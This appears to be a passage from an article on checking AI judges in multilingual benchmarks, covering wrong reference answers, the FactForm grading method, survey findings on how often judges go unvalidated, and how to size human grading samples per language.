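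When judges failed to follow a wrong reference, they most often rejected a reply that matched it. A judge that does this may still reject the correct reply for not matching. Judges were also more likely to overrule an absurd reference than a plausible one, so they might overrule a reference that lists a bird among countries but enforce one with a date that translation had changed from CE to BCE. For GPT-4o, firmer instructions reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made them worse when the wrong reference was random.

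The English reference in Yeom and colleagues' prompt offers some protection, since translation errors can't affect it. But if it conflicts with the translated reference, the judge still has to choose between them, and the English reference can't correct a mistranslated question.

Reference answers can also be incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that a judge using only the references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 English answers and wrongly accepted 5. Their alternative, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm consults a short note that a model has written from Wikipedia after seeing only the question, so the answer can't influence the note.

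On 998 new answers, FactForm cut the average penalty on correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082, on a scale where 1 means complete rejection. It also raised the average credit for wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. In a hallucination benchmark, that means fewer false alarms but more missed hallucinations. Feng and colleagues tested the method only in English, and it may be weaker in languages with a small Wikipedia.

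### Validating the judge in each language

Many researchers skip the check that would reveal these errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with little training text. In eight, researchers did no direct check of the judge. In 23, they compared it with human or reference labels in at least one language. Sometimes they did this only in English, as when the developers of a judge for dialogue in five languages compared it with human ratings.

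A single correction for all non-English languages wouldn't work, because AI judges are sometimes too generous and sometimes too strict. The survey cites Hada and colleagues' study of nine languages, in which GPT-4 was too generous as a judge, especially in languages with less training text. Yeom and colleagues' judge was too strict on free-text answers in Hindi. Their multiple-choice results show that judges have to be checked on each dataset as well as in each language.

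The remedy is to have people grade a sample of answers in each language and dataset, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare the two. If judge and person disagree on a share d of n answers, and the errors in the two directions nearly cancel, the margin of error on the judge's net bias is about

1.96 × √(d / n)

At the 20% disagreement rate found in Basque, the margin of error is 12 points with 50 graded answers, 6 with 200 and 3 with 800. A sample of 50 can reveal a judge that has failed completely, but it is too small to show that two languages differ by 5 points. The sample should also include answers from every model being compared, since a judge may grade some models more harshly than others.

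Careful sampling reduces the amount of human labelling needed by concentrating it on doubtful answers while still checking some of the apparently easy ones. Feng and colleagues ran several automatic graders on their 998 answers and had people label all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other AI judges. They also had people label a random 233 of the remaining 831, and gave these 233 more weight in the totals to represent the unlabelled answers.

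Human graders also need to check the facts, because a person who only compares a reply with the reference will grade wrongly when the reference is wrong, just as an AI judge that relies on the reference does. Feng and colleagues took their answers from a collection in which people had labelled each answer by whether it agreed with the reference, and they estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct. Their own annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. In a translated test, graders who do this in the target language can catch a mistranslated reference that both the judge and the original reviewers accepted.
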